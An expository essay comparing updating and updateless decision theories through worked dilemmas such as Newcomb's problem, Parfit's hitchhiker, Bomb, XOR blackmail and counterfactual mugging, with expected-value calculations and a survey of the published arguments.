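# Updateless and updating decision theories: what each gains and loses in dilemma games

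## Choosing an act after learning and choosing a policy before

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and wants. Beliefs are represented as probabilities and wants as numbers called utilities, which for simplicity can be dollars. On the standard account, the best choice is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Agents usually learn something before they act, such as a forecast, the contents of a box, or which of two players they are, so the best choice can depend on whether they use their probabilities from before or after learning it. An updating decision theory uses the probabilities from after. An updateless theory uses the probabilities from before, and the agent carries out the plan that looked best under them, even when it now knows that it will lose by doing so.

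Choosing an act after learning and choosing a policy before rarely lead to different behavior in ordinary life. They do in a family of dilemmas, most of which include someone who can predict the agent. In these dilemmas, an agent can end up worse off for using its self-knowledge, which here means knowing what it has observed, which player it is, when it is deciding, and what procedure it runs.

### Two rules and a horse race

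In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow consider a gambler who can bet on a horse called Red Rum, gaining $1 if the horse wins and losing $1 if it doesn't. Before deciding whether to bet, the gambler can hear a tip for free. Ahmed and Salow leave the probabilities as variables. Suppose the tip is good half the time, and Red Rum wins 80% of the time after a good tip and 30% of the time after a bad one.

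The prior is the set of probabilities the gambler holds before the tip. The tip is the observation, and betting and not betting are the acts. A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, so this problem has four policies: always bet, never bet, bet only after a good tip, and bet only after a bad tip. A branch is one way events could go, as seen from the prior, so the good tip and the bad tip begin different branches.

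The updating rule tells an agent that has observed *o* to do the act *a* with the highest value after learning:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o]$$

The updateless rule tells it to find the policy π with the highest prior value, and then to do whatever that policy assigns to *o*:

$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximise } \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi], \text{ then do } \pi(o)$$

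In the race, a bet after a good tip is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = $0.60, and a bet after a bad tip is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −$0.40. The updating gambler therefore bets after a good tip and otherwise keeps the dollar. The updateless gambler compares the four policies before hearing the tip. Always betting has a prior value of $0.10, never betting is worth $0, betting only after a bad tip is worth −$0.20, and betting only after a good tip is worth $0.30. The updateless gambler therefore chooses to bet only after a good tip, and the two gamblers behave identically.

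This is no accident of the numbers. If nothing in the story depends on the agent's policy except through the act it actually performs, the prior value of a policy breaks up into one term for each observation:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \sum_o P(o)\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi(o), o]$$

Each term involves only the act that the policy assigns to one observation, so the best policy can be found by choosing the best act for each observation separately. The best act for *o* is the one an updating agent would pick on seeing *o*.

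### Good's theorem

The same arithmetic underlies a well-known result about information, which the statistician I. J. Good published in a three-page note in 1967. The note answered a puzzle of A. J. Ayer's, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A horse has one probability of winning relative to a little evidence and another relative to a lot, and each is correct relative to its own evidence, so why prefer the second? Good answered that free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of an agent who will use it well, and raises it whenever the evidence might change the choice. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports an unpublished version by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s, and Torsell finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

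The proof compares two quantities. Let g(k, j) be what act *j* contributes to expected payoff in the cases where the observation comes out as *k*. An agent who looks first can take the best act for each result. An agent who doesn't look must take one act for all of them. And

$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

with equality only if a single act is best for every result. Ahmed and Salow put it in terms of taxes. A government that wants the largest total income, and may pick the best tax regime for each state separately, will do at least as well as under any uniform national regime, since it could always pick the same one everywhere. In the horse race a gambler who refuses the tip can only always bet or never bet, and gets $0.10 at best; listening lifts that to $0.30. The guarantee concerns expectations. A particular tip can still mislead.

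Skyrms notes that the proof assumes the agent is sure that it will condition on the result and then choose the best act. The proof also assumes that the experiment leaves the world unchanged. He illustrates the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up.

### Newcomb's problem: causal, evidential and functional theories

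Both rules contain the phrase "given that the agent does *a*" (or follows π), and the meaning of that phrase is a second point of dispute. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted one-boxing.

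Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. The predictor has left, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes. If the probability that the million is there is *p*, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. Since the predictor usually predicts this, such agents average $11,000.

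Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the expected outcome conditional on doing them, so it favors the act that would be the best news. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full, so an EDT agent one-boxes, expecting $990,000 (99% of $1,000,000) rather than the $11,000 expected from two-boxing. The same reasoning looks foolish in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. On the usual formulation, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. The agent loses the pleasure of smoking without lowering the risk of cancer.

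*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and compares what would follow from each possible output. The predictor has, in effect, run the same function, so her prediction varies with the agent's output, just as two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum. The FDT agent expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes. A lesion does not run the function, so the same agent smokes. The theory's weak point is that it needs a map of what depends on a function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has shown how to work out this map from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

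Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also attends to what depends on the agent's algorithm, and it puts the refusal to update at the centre. The pseudonymous AlephNeil, in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, boils it down to choosing the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility. (Dai's first version evaluated single acts; the later UDT 1.1 chooses whole policies.)

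### The prisoner's dilemma, and the same game against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a stranger whose choice has no connection with one's own, defecting yields 2 more than cooperating if the stranger cooperates and 1 more if the stranger defects. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

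*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game between two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is identical. A CDT agent still treats its copy's move as something it can't affect. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1, which is always larger. Both copies therefore defect, and each gets 1. EDT and FDT agents compare only the outcomes in which the moves match, and they cooperate because mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1.

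The copy needn't be perfect. If the opponent makes the same move as the agent with probability *q*, whichever move that is, the expected payoff is 3*q* for cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) for defecting, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. At the 90% that Soares and Fallenstein mention, cooperating yields 2.7 and defecting 1.4. Many decision theorists still hold that defecting against one's copy is rational, for the reason the CDT agent gives.

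### Updateless is a separate choice

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that decision theories differ on two separate questions, so they don't fit on a single line from CDT (updating) to FDT (updateless). The first is whether to read "given that the agent chooses this option" in terms of evidence, physical cause or logical dependence. The second is whether to choose an act and condition on what one has observed, or to choose a policy and not condition. Each of the six combinations is a possible theory. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million.

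| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updating CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updating FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless FDT (usually just "FDT") | one box | one box | cooperate |

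The updateless CDT agent one-boxes because the predictor responds to the agent's policy, so setting the policy causes the prediction, even though the act itself comes too late to affect it. The agent still defects against its copy, because both policies come from the same source code and a physical intervention on one does not change the other. The last column is the same for the updating and the updateless member of each pair, because players in the game against a copy observe nothing before they move and so have nothing to update on. Cooperation between copies therefore does not depend on being updateless.

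MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that still conditions on its observation will, in almost any reasonable problem, do just what an ordinary updating agent does, even if it compares whole policies.

### Where the two rules part

The agreement in the horse race depended on each term of the sum containing only one act. In a modified version, a sponsor predicts the gambler perfectly. After a good tip, the sponsor pays the gambler $1, but only if the gambler would have bet after a bad one. The sponsor pays nothing after a bad tip.

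Always betting now has a prior value of 0.5 × (0.60 + 1) + 0.5 × (−0.40) = $0.60, while betting only after a good tip is still worth $0.30. The updateless gambler therefore always bets. The updating gambler declines after a bad tip, because the bet then loses 40 cents on average and the sponsor adds nothing. Because this refusal is predictable, the updating gambler doesn't get the sponsor's dollar after a good tip either.

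The two methods can differ when what happens in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another. AlephNeil describes agents like the sponsor as "telepathic robots", machines whose behaviour depends on the player's strategy for a situation whether or not that situation arises. If the game involves only the player and chance, and the player doesn't forget, working backwards with ordinary updating gives the right answer. The policy can also affect the probability of each observation. The factor P(*o*) in the sum then changes with π, and the best policy can no longer be found by choosing the best act for each observation separately.

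Good's theorem fails in the same way. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls the missing premise by its usual name, act-state independence, and notes that more information can lower expected utility when acts alter the probabilities of states. Skyrms gave an example for EDT in which a predictor offers the agent a free look into Newcomb's opaque box, having accounted for the offer in its prediction. An EDT agent declines because it knows that it would take both boxes whatever it saw, which would be bad news about the contents.

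Skyrms thought CDT was immune to this problem, but a case in the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* suggests otherwise. An agent may look out of the window to see whether it is raining before it chooses a black or a white box. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to look, the black box holds $1 and the white box is empty. If she expected it not to look, the white box holds $2 and the black box is empty. A CDT agent who puts the chances at 50:50 takes the white box without looking, for an expected $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box, which had an expected value of 50 cents beforehand. The harm comes from the agent learning that it looked, which is self-knowledge, and not from what it learns about the weather.

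Despite the name, an updateless agent still responds to what it observes, because its policy takes the observation as input. In the race without a sponsor, for example, the updateless gambler acts differently after different tips. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that when the observation changes from *x* to *y*, a CDT agent conditions on *y* instead of *x*, while an FDT agent evaluates its procedure's output on *y* instead of its output on *x*. The observation determines which entry of the policy applies, but the agent chose that entry using its prior.

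The agent also doesn't need to have drawn up its policy in advance. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, it can work out what it would have wanted to commit to when the time comes to act, and then do that. The sponsored gambler who has just heard a bad tip can still calculate that Red Rum now has a 30% chance and that the bet loses 40 cents on average. It bets because it still gives the bad tip its old weight of one half, which makes the loss 20 cents, less than the 50 cents it counts from half of the sponsor's dollar.

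## Paying after the benefit has arrived: the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

The sponsored gambler places a losing bet in one branch to gain a dollar in another. In some of the best-known dilemmas of this family, the benefit and the cost fall in the same branch and the benefit comes first, so the agent can see that it already has what it wanted when the time comes to pay. An updating agent then keeps its money, because paying can no longer bring it anything.

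### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers her a large reward for a lift home. He has no money with him, so he can pay only once they arrive. When he lies, a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for himself, a trait Parfit calls being "never self-denying". Once he is home, paying would be worse for him than not paying, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, and she leaves him in the desert for the night.

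Deciding to keep the promise would get the man home, but he knows he won't keep it, and Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. The man could decide to pay only if he believed that he had stopped being never self-denying, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true. Without that assumption, the man would do best to be wrong about himself. If he wrongly thought himself honest, he could promise sincerely, get his lift and then keep the money.

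In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which has higher stakes, the agent is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent sees nothing further to gain by paying, and an EDT agent would regard paying as bad news because it would mean being $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there.

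To compare the policies, count survival as $1,000,000 and suppose the agent has $1,000 in the bank. An agent with the policy of paying reaches the city 99% of the time and ends with $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time the driver misjudges it, and only the $1,000 is left:

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = \$990{,}010$$

An agent with the policy of not paying reaches the city 1% of the time, and then has both its life and its money:

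$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = \$11{,}000$$

(Whether a bank balance is worth anything to the dead changes each figure by less than $1,000.)

With these stakes, paying has the higher prior value as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, which is far below 99%. According to the entry on the problem at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, a driver who is fairly good at reading faces would be enough, provided the agent values the improvement in its chances more than the fare.

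### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor supplies the million exactly when she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing it. The agent may see a full box or an empty one, so there are four policies. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, their prior values are:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Prior value |
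|---|---|---|
| take one box | take both | $990,010 |
| take one box | take one box | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take one box | $10,010 |

The two policies that leave the $1,000 when the other box is full are worth about ninety times as much as the two that don't. But an agent looking at a full box gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. CDT and EDT agents condition on what they see, so they take both boxes.

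EDT one-boxes in the ordinary version, where one-boxing is good news about the opaque box, but two-boxes when the boxes are transparent. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who can see the contents already has that news, so its choice reveals nothing more about them. Seeing the contents therefore lowers an EDT agent's expected payoff from $990,000 to $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares note that such an agent would pay for a blindfold. The blindfold is worth up to $979,000 if the predictor takes it into account.

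An updateless agent gains slightly from seeing what is in the boxes. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that an FDT agent does better with transparent boxes than with opaque ones. The average gain is $10, because in the 1% of cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, the agent sees this and takes the $1,000.

The exact wording of the prediction matters. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a demon who simply predicts whether a participant will take one box or two. If a participant's policy is to take one box when the million is there and both when it isn't, either forecast will come true. A participant with the opposite policy would make either forecast false, so nobody could predict their choice perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by having the predictor forecast only the response to a full box.

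Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that leaving the $1,000 is precisely equivalent to paying the driver in the desert. The expected values match, since in either problem the policy of leaving or paying the money is worth $990,010 and the policy of keeping it is worth $11,000. Yet many people think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent facing two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the cases differently because of how the stories are told. One story dwells on money left in a box and the other on death in the desert, and cheating the driver means betraying someone who has just saved one's life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But this supports paying no more than it supports taking both boxes, since the moral overtones of the hitchhiker story could equally be misleading people into thinking that a purely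 self-interested agent should pay.

The driver in the hitchhiker problem detects lies, so an agent who sincerely but wrongly believes it will pay gets its ride. But the predictor in the transparent boxes problem forecasts what the agent will do, so a mistaken belief about its own behavior won't help the agent unless her forecast relies on that belief.

### What the payer gives up

If the predictor never errs, every agent that would leave the $1,000 sees a full box and gets $1,000,000, while every agent that would take both sees an empty box and gets $1,000. An updating agent that imagines itself in front of a full box compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, but no policy leads to the larger sum.

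An agent that would not pay is never asked to, so the updateless agent's $1,000 is a loss only compared with an outcome that no agent reaches. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, agents that refuse to pay do face the request, and they leave richer than those that pay.

An agent facing a full box could also infer from the predictor's perfect record that it will leave the $1,000. A CDT agent that inferred this would still rank taking both boxes higher, because it evaluates each act while holding the contents fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares admit to being somewhat tempted by the thought that an agent who sees both boxes full could defy the prediction and take everything.

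With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a few agents do break free. Out of 100 agents that would take both boxes, one can expect to find the million there and leave with $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than any one-boxer gets. The other 99 leave with $1,000 each. Out of 100 agents that would take one box, 99 leave with $1,000,000. Schwarz, who defends two-boxing here, stresses that among agents who actually see the million, those who follow CDT do better. He is right about that group, and the group contains 99 one-boxers for every two-boxer. Comparing agents who see the same boxes favors taking both, while comparing agents who enter the same problem favors taking one. (If the predictor is so weak that the agent can calculate her forecast for itself, a separate difficulty arises.)

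Parfit accepted that the stranded man would be better off if he were trustworthy, but still thought that paying was irrational. Under the self-interest theory he was examining, the man should make himself trustworthy if he can. He will then pay the stranger, and act irrationally in doing so. Parfit denied that this makes the theory fail in its own terms, because the theory does not require the man to remain someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He compared the theory to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the doctor has done nothing wrong.

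Yudkowsky and Soares reject the split between disposition and act. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance to paying, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. Parfit's reformed driver and their FDT agent therefore both pay the reward, and the dispute is over whether to call the payment rational, which can seem a merely verbal question when $1,000 is at stake.

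### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes the same disagreement much harder to dismiss. It describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box it would choose. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she put nothing in it. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so it has no reason to protect its reputation or prepare for later dilemmas.

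CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left and burns. It reasons that if its procedure output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same, and the box would have been empty.

The prior values show why. Let ε be the predictor's error rate and *B* the dollar equivalent of burning to death, and suppose that the prediction concerns what the agent does on seeing a bomb. An agent that would take Left almost always finds the box empty and pays nothing. It meets the bomb only when the predictor errs. An agent that would take Right almost always finds the bomb and pays $100. When the predictor errs about this agent, it finds Left empty and takes it for free. So

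$$V(\text{Left}) = -\varepsilon B, \qquad V(\text{Right}) = -100\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

If *B* is $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker problem, and ε is one in a trillion trillion, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $0.000000000000000001, compared with just under $100 for taking Right. Left has the higher prior value unless the agent values its life at more than about a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

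Taking Left is a bad policy with an ordinary predictor. If she is right 99% of the time, taking Left costs 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000 on average and taking Right costs $99, so an updateless agent with the same values takes Right. The two policies break even at an error rate of about one in ten thousand. The updateless agent also pays the $100 if its prior leaves a chance of more than one in ten thousand that someone has put a bomb in the box whatever the agent would do. A reader who balks at taking Left may partly be refusing to believe the stipulated error rate, but the objection has to be judged on the assumption that the rate is correct.

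MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act will yield should choose the act that yields the most. He regards this as a basic constraint on any decision theory, since without uncertainty there is no need for expected utilities. The agent in front of the bomb can be certain that Left means burning and Right means losing $100, yet FDT recommends Left. MacAskill thinks this is far less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. He anticipates the complaint that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, and answers that a principle about near-certainty would support the same objection.

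In the transparent boxes, the one-boxer gives up a small amount in the common case where the predictor was right. In Bomb, an agent who takes Left on seeing the bomb suffers an enormous loss in the one case where the predictor was wrong. An agent who reads the predictor's note and takes Left knows that the prediction was wrong, and that the connection that makes Left a good policy did not hold this time.

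Abram Demski, a researcher who defends UDT, replies in the comments beneath MacAskill's critique that taking Left is optimal given the probabilities stated in the problem. Out of a trillion trillion agents that would take Left, about one burns, while nearly all of those that would take Right lose $100. Demski argues that objecting from the position of the one who burns is like objecting to a good gamble after losing it. He also holds that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. If the story contained only a box that kills and a box that costs $100, an FDT agent would take the second box. But MacAskill's story also includes a predictor and her error rate, which imply other branches, and an updateless agent gives those branches nearly all the weight.

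The comparison with a gambler is imperfect because the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right, whereas a gambler whose dice have landed has nothing left to choose. A defender of FDT can reply that if the agent would take Right at this point, the predictor would have expected it to. A rule such as "follow FDT except where it would mean burning to death" amounts to the policy of taking Right, and an agent that follows it almost always finds a bomb and pays $100. This shows that an agent can't have the benefits of the Left policy while planning to abandon it. It doesn't explain why an agent that has already found the bomb should still care about the policy.

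MacAskill also doubts that prior value is a sensible standard. Someone who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but found the opposite after tasting both, should choose hummus, even though her prior favored avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like, so this policy also has her choose hummus after tasting both. The case resembles the horse race without a sponsor, where updating and updateless agents act alike, so it gives no reason to reject the updateless rule. It doesn't support taking Left in Bomb either, because there the two rules lead to different choices.

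*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* appeals to subjunctive dependence, Yudkowsky and Soares's term for the way the predictor's forecast varies with the output of the agent's decision procedure. This dependence leads an FDT agent to one-box in Newcomb's problem. In Bomb, though, it supports the general policy of taking Left but doesn't help the agent whose choice the predictor got wrong.

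Another commenter on the critique asks what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If it saw an empty Left box, the prediction depends only on what the agent would do with an empty box, and the best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb. An updateless agent with this policy finds a bomb once in a trillion trillion cases and then pays $100 to avoid it. The agent never knowingly burns, so the objection no longer applies. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* restores the conflict by stipulating that the prediction was about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

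In that case the simulation sees a bomb too, and an agent looking at one cannot tell whether it is the person or the simulation. This gives even an updating CDT agent some reason to take Left, provided it cares about the real person, because if it is the simulation, taking Left will cause the predictor to leave out the bomb. The strength of this reason depends on what the agent expects itself to do. Suppose it gives equal weight to each occasion on which someone sees a bomb. If it expects to take Left, it will conclude that it is almost certainly the simulation, because the simulation always sees a bomb and the real person almost never does. If it expects to take Right, it will put the chance at about one half, because both of them see a bomb, and an even chance of burning to death outweighs an even chance of saving somebody $100. The argument therefore works mainly for agents that already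 expect to take Left.

It also fails for someone who cares only about whoever "I" happens to be. She can reason that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left will burn her, so she should take Right. The commenter who raises this grants that UDT cannot express such a preference. It assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is oneself, so a UDT agent has to treat its copies' interests as its own. He considers this a defect for humans, who plausibly do have such selfish values. Another participant objects that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter answers that she has not bound herself, and concedes that he has no reply to someone who therefore takes Right.

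A predictor also does not have to simulate the agent. She could predict from the agent's DNA at birth, as in an example from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024). Agents who see the bomb would then have no reason to suspect that they are in a simulation. Without the appeal to simulation, the defense of Left depends on whether a policy's prior value can justify an act whose dreadful result the agent already knows.

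### XOR blackmail

In the hitchhiker problem, updating leads an agent to keep its money when the best policy is to pay. Updating has the opposite effect on an EDT agent in XOR blackmail, where the agent pays even though the best policy is to keep the money. "XOR" means "exclusive or", the logical term for exactly one of two things being true.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would mean $1,000,000 in damage. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether the agent would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse. The agent receives the letter, which explains all of this.

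An EDT agent conditions on having the letter. If she pays, the house must be sound and she loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, it must have termites and she loses $1,000,000, so she pays. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for her to make this choice. If it forecasts correctly 99% of the time and the prior probability of termites is 1%, she expects to lose about $1,100 by paying and $500,000 by refusing.

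But paying does nothing to the termites. Let *p* be the prior probability that the house has them, and let the predictor be perfect again. An agent with the policy of refusing loses only the damage:

$$\text{refuse: } p \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

An agent with the policy of paying suffers the same damage equally often, without a letter, and also pays whenever the house is sound:

$$\text{pay: } p \times 1{,}000{,}000 + (1-p) \times 1{,}000$$

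Paying therefore costs (1 − *p*) × $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Imagine 10,000 homeowners, 100 of whom have termites. If all of them would refuse, the letter goes to the 100 with termites. If all of them would pay, it goes to the other 9,900, who pay $9.9 million in total. The termites do $100 million of damage in either case. Letter-holders who pay look far luckier than those who refuse, but only because the policy of paying brings the letter to people with sound houses.

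The agent's policy affects what it sees in both the transparent boxes and the letter problem, but a full box contains a million dollars, while the letter only provides information. A CDT agent refuses to pay even after updating on the letter, because paying cannot cause the house to be free of termites. An FDT agent refuses because its output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. An EDT agent that chose its policy using its prior probabilities would also refuse, since before the letter arrives its policy carries no information about termites. An agent pays only if it both conditions on the letter and treats its own act as evidence.

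The problem began as Evidential Blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein's story about a stock-trading AI system. The system thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly asks for $100 million on the same terms as in the letter. A system that would refuse expects to lose $600,000. One that would pay expects to lose $100.2 million, because it also pays the researcher in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal.

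Soares and Fallenstein designed XOR blackmail to get around a standard defense of EDT, which Ellery Eells developed for problems like the smoking lesion. If an agent notices its own craving to smoke, then smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so it may as well smoke. Such self-knowledge doesn't help in XOR blackmail. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an EDT agent that knows it is going to pay still compares paying with what it would learn by refusing, and pays. It can refuse only if it gives paying a probability of zero, because then it cannot condition on paying.

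## Paying for a benefit that went to another branch: counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker is already home when he pays the driver, and an agent who leaves the $1,000 can already see the million. In counterfactual mugging, when the agent has to pay, it knows that the benefit went to a branch that didn't happen and will never arrive.

### The offer

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines an honest predictor, Omega, that tells an agent it has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have asked for nothing, but it would have predicted whether the agent would hand over the $100 after tails, and given the agent $10,000 if so.

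An agent with the policy of refusing gets nothing in either branch. The policy of paying has a prior value of

$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = \$4{,}950$$

so an updateless agent pays. After learning that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so an updating agent keeps its money. It doesn't matter much which updating theory the agent follows. A CDT agent sees that paying would cause nothing good. For an EDT agent that has conditioned on tails, paying is no evidence of a prize. An updating FDT agent accepts that its procedure's output would have determined what Omega did after heads, but it now gives heads a probability of zero. TDT, the predecessor of FDT, also updates on the coin and so refuses.

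Nesov closes off several ways of making the payment worthwhile after all. The agent first hears of the game when the coin has already landed. With advance notice it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused Omega, and then even an updating agent would pay the $100. Omega will never return, so the agent can't be investing in later rounds. And on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some world, which might mean that another version of the agent really does collect the $10,000. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all such worlds. (A comment beneath his post credits the philosopher Kenny Easwaran with reporting a similar problem, due to Korff, in 2007.)

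Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each play once. About 500 of the payers collect $10,000 and the other 500 lose $100, for a total gain of $4.95 million. The refusers get nothing. But about 500 refusers also see tails, and each of them ends up $100 ahead of each payer who sees tails. This differs from Newcomb's problem, where a perfect predictor never lets a two-boxer see a full box. In Nesov's problem, half of the refusers do face the situation in which refusing is attractive, and they save $100 by refusing.

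*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) acknowledges that acting updatelessly instead of updating means, by definition, doing something that at first looks bad from one's current perspective. Someone who isn't already updateless therefore needs a reason to pay other than that UDT recommends it.

One commenter on Nesov's post argues for paying by imagining that Omega instead announces that the coin landed heads, and that it would have handed over $10,000 if its simulation of the agent had paid. The agent would then wish it were the sort that pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, the commenter argues, it should want to be that sort of agent now. Another participant objects that the coin has already landed tails, so the two possibilities are no longer equally likely. Refusers who see heads regret missing $10,000, and payers who see tails regret losing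 $100. Weighting these regrets equally favors paying, but it uses the odds from before the toss, which the second participant rejects. Both sides agree that an agent who knew of the game beforehand would want to commit to paying, so the dispute is about whether an agent that made no such commitment should pay.

A more ordinary version, also from the comments, has a lottery with $100 tickets and a $10,000 prize. Two tickets remain, one of which must win. The sellers call while you are out, so your neighbor Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Several participants think you owe it to him, and one points out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you also have a long friendship with Bob and would like him to do such favors again. The story also doesn't include the condition that he would have kept the prize if you were the sort of person who wouldn't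 repay him. These differences could explain the feeling of debt without giving any weight to the branch where the ticket won. Once they are removed, both the case and one's reluctance to pay are much closer to those in Nesov's version.

### How good the predictor has to be

Omega doesn't need to be perfect. Let it predict the agent's response correctly with probability *q*, whether the agent would pay or refuse, and call the cost *C* and the prize *G*. After tails, Omega asks for *C* whatever it has predicted. After heads, it gives *G* to anyone it expects would have paid, which includes a fraction *q* of the payers and a fraction 1 − *q* of the refusers:

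$$V(\text{pay}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(qG - C), \qquad V(\text{refuse}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)G$$

Subtracting the second from the first shows that paying has the higher prior value when

$$(2q - 1)\,G > C$$

With Nesov's amounts, paying has the higher expected value before the coin toss if *q* exceeds 50.5%. At 75% accuracy, paying is worth $3,700 and refusing is worth $1,250. At 99%, the figures are $4,900 and $50.

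The factor 2*q* − 1 can be interpreted as the probability that an Omega with accuracy *q* reads the agent correctly rather than guessing at random. Similarly, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* models a predictor with 75% accuracy as one who simulates the agent half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. Payers and refusers do equally well when Omega guesses, so only the readings give the agent a reason to pay.

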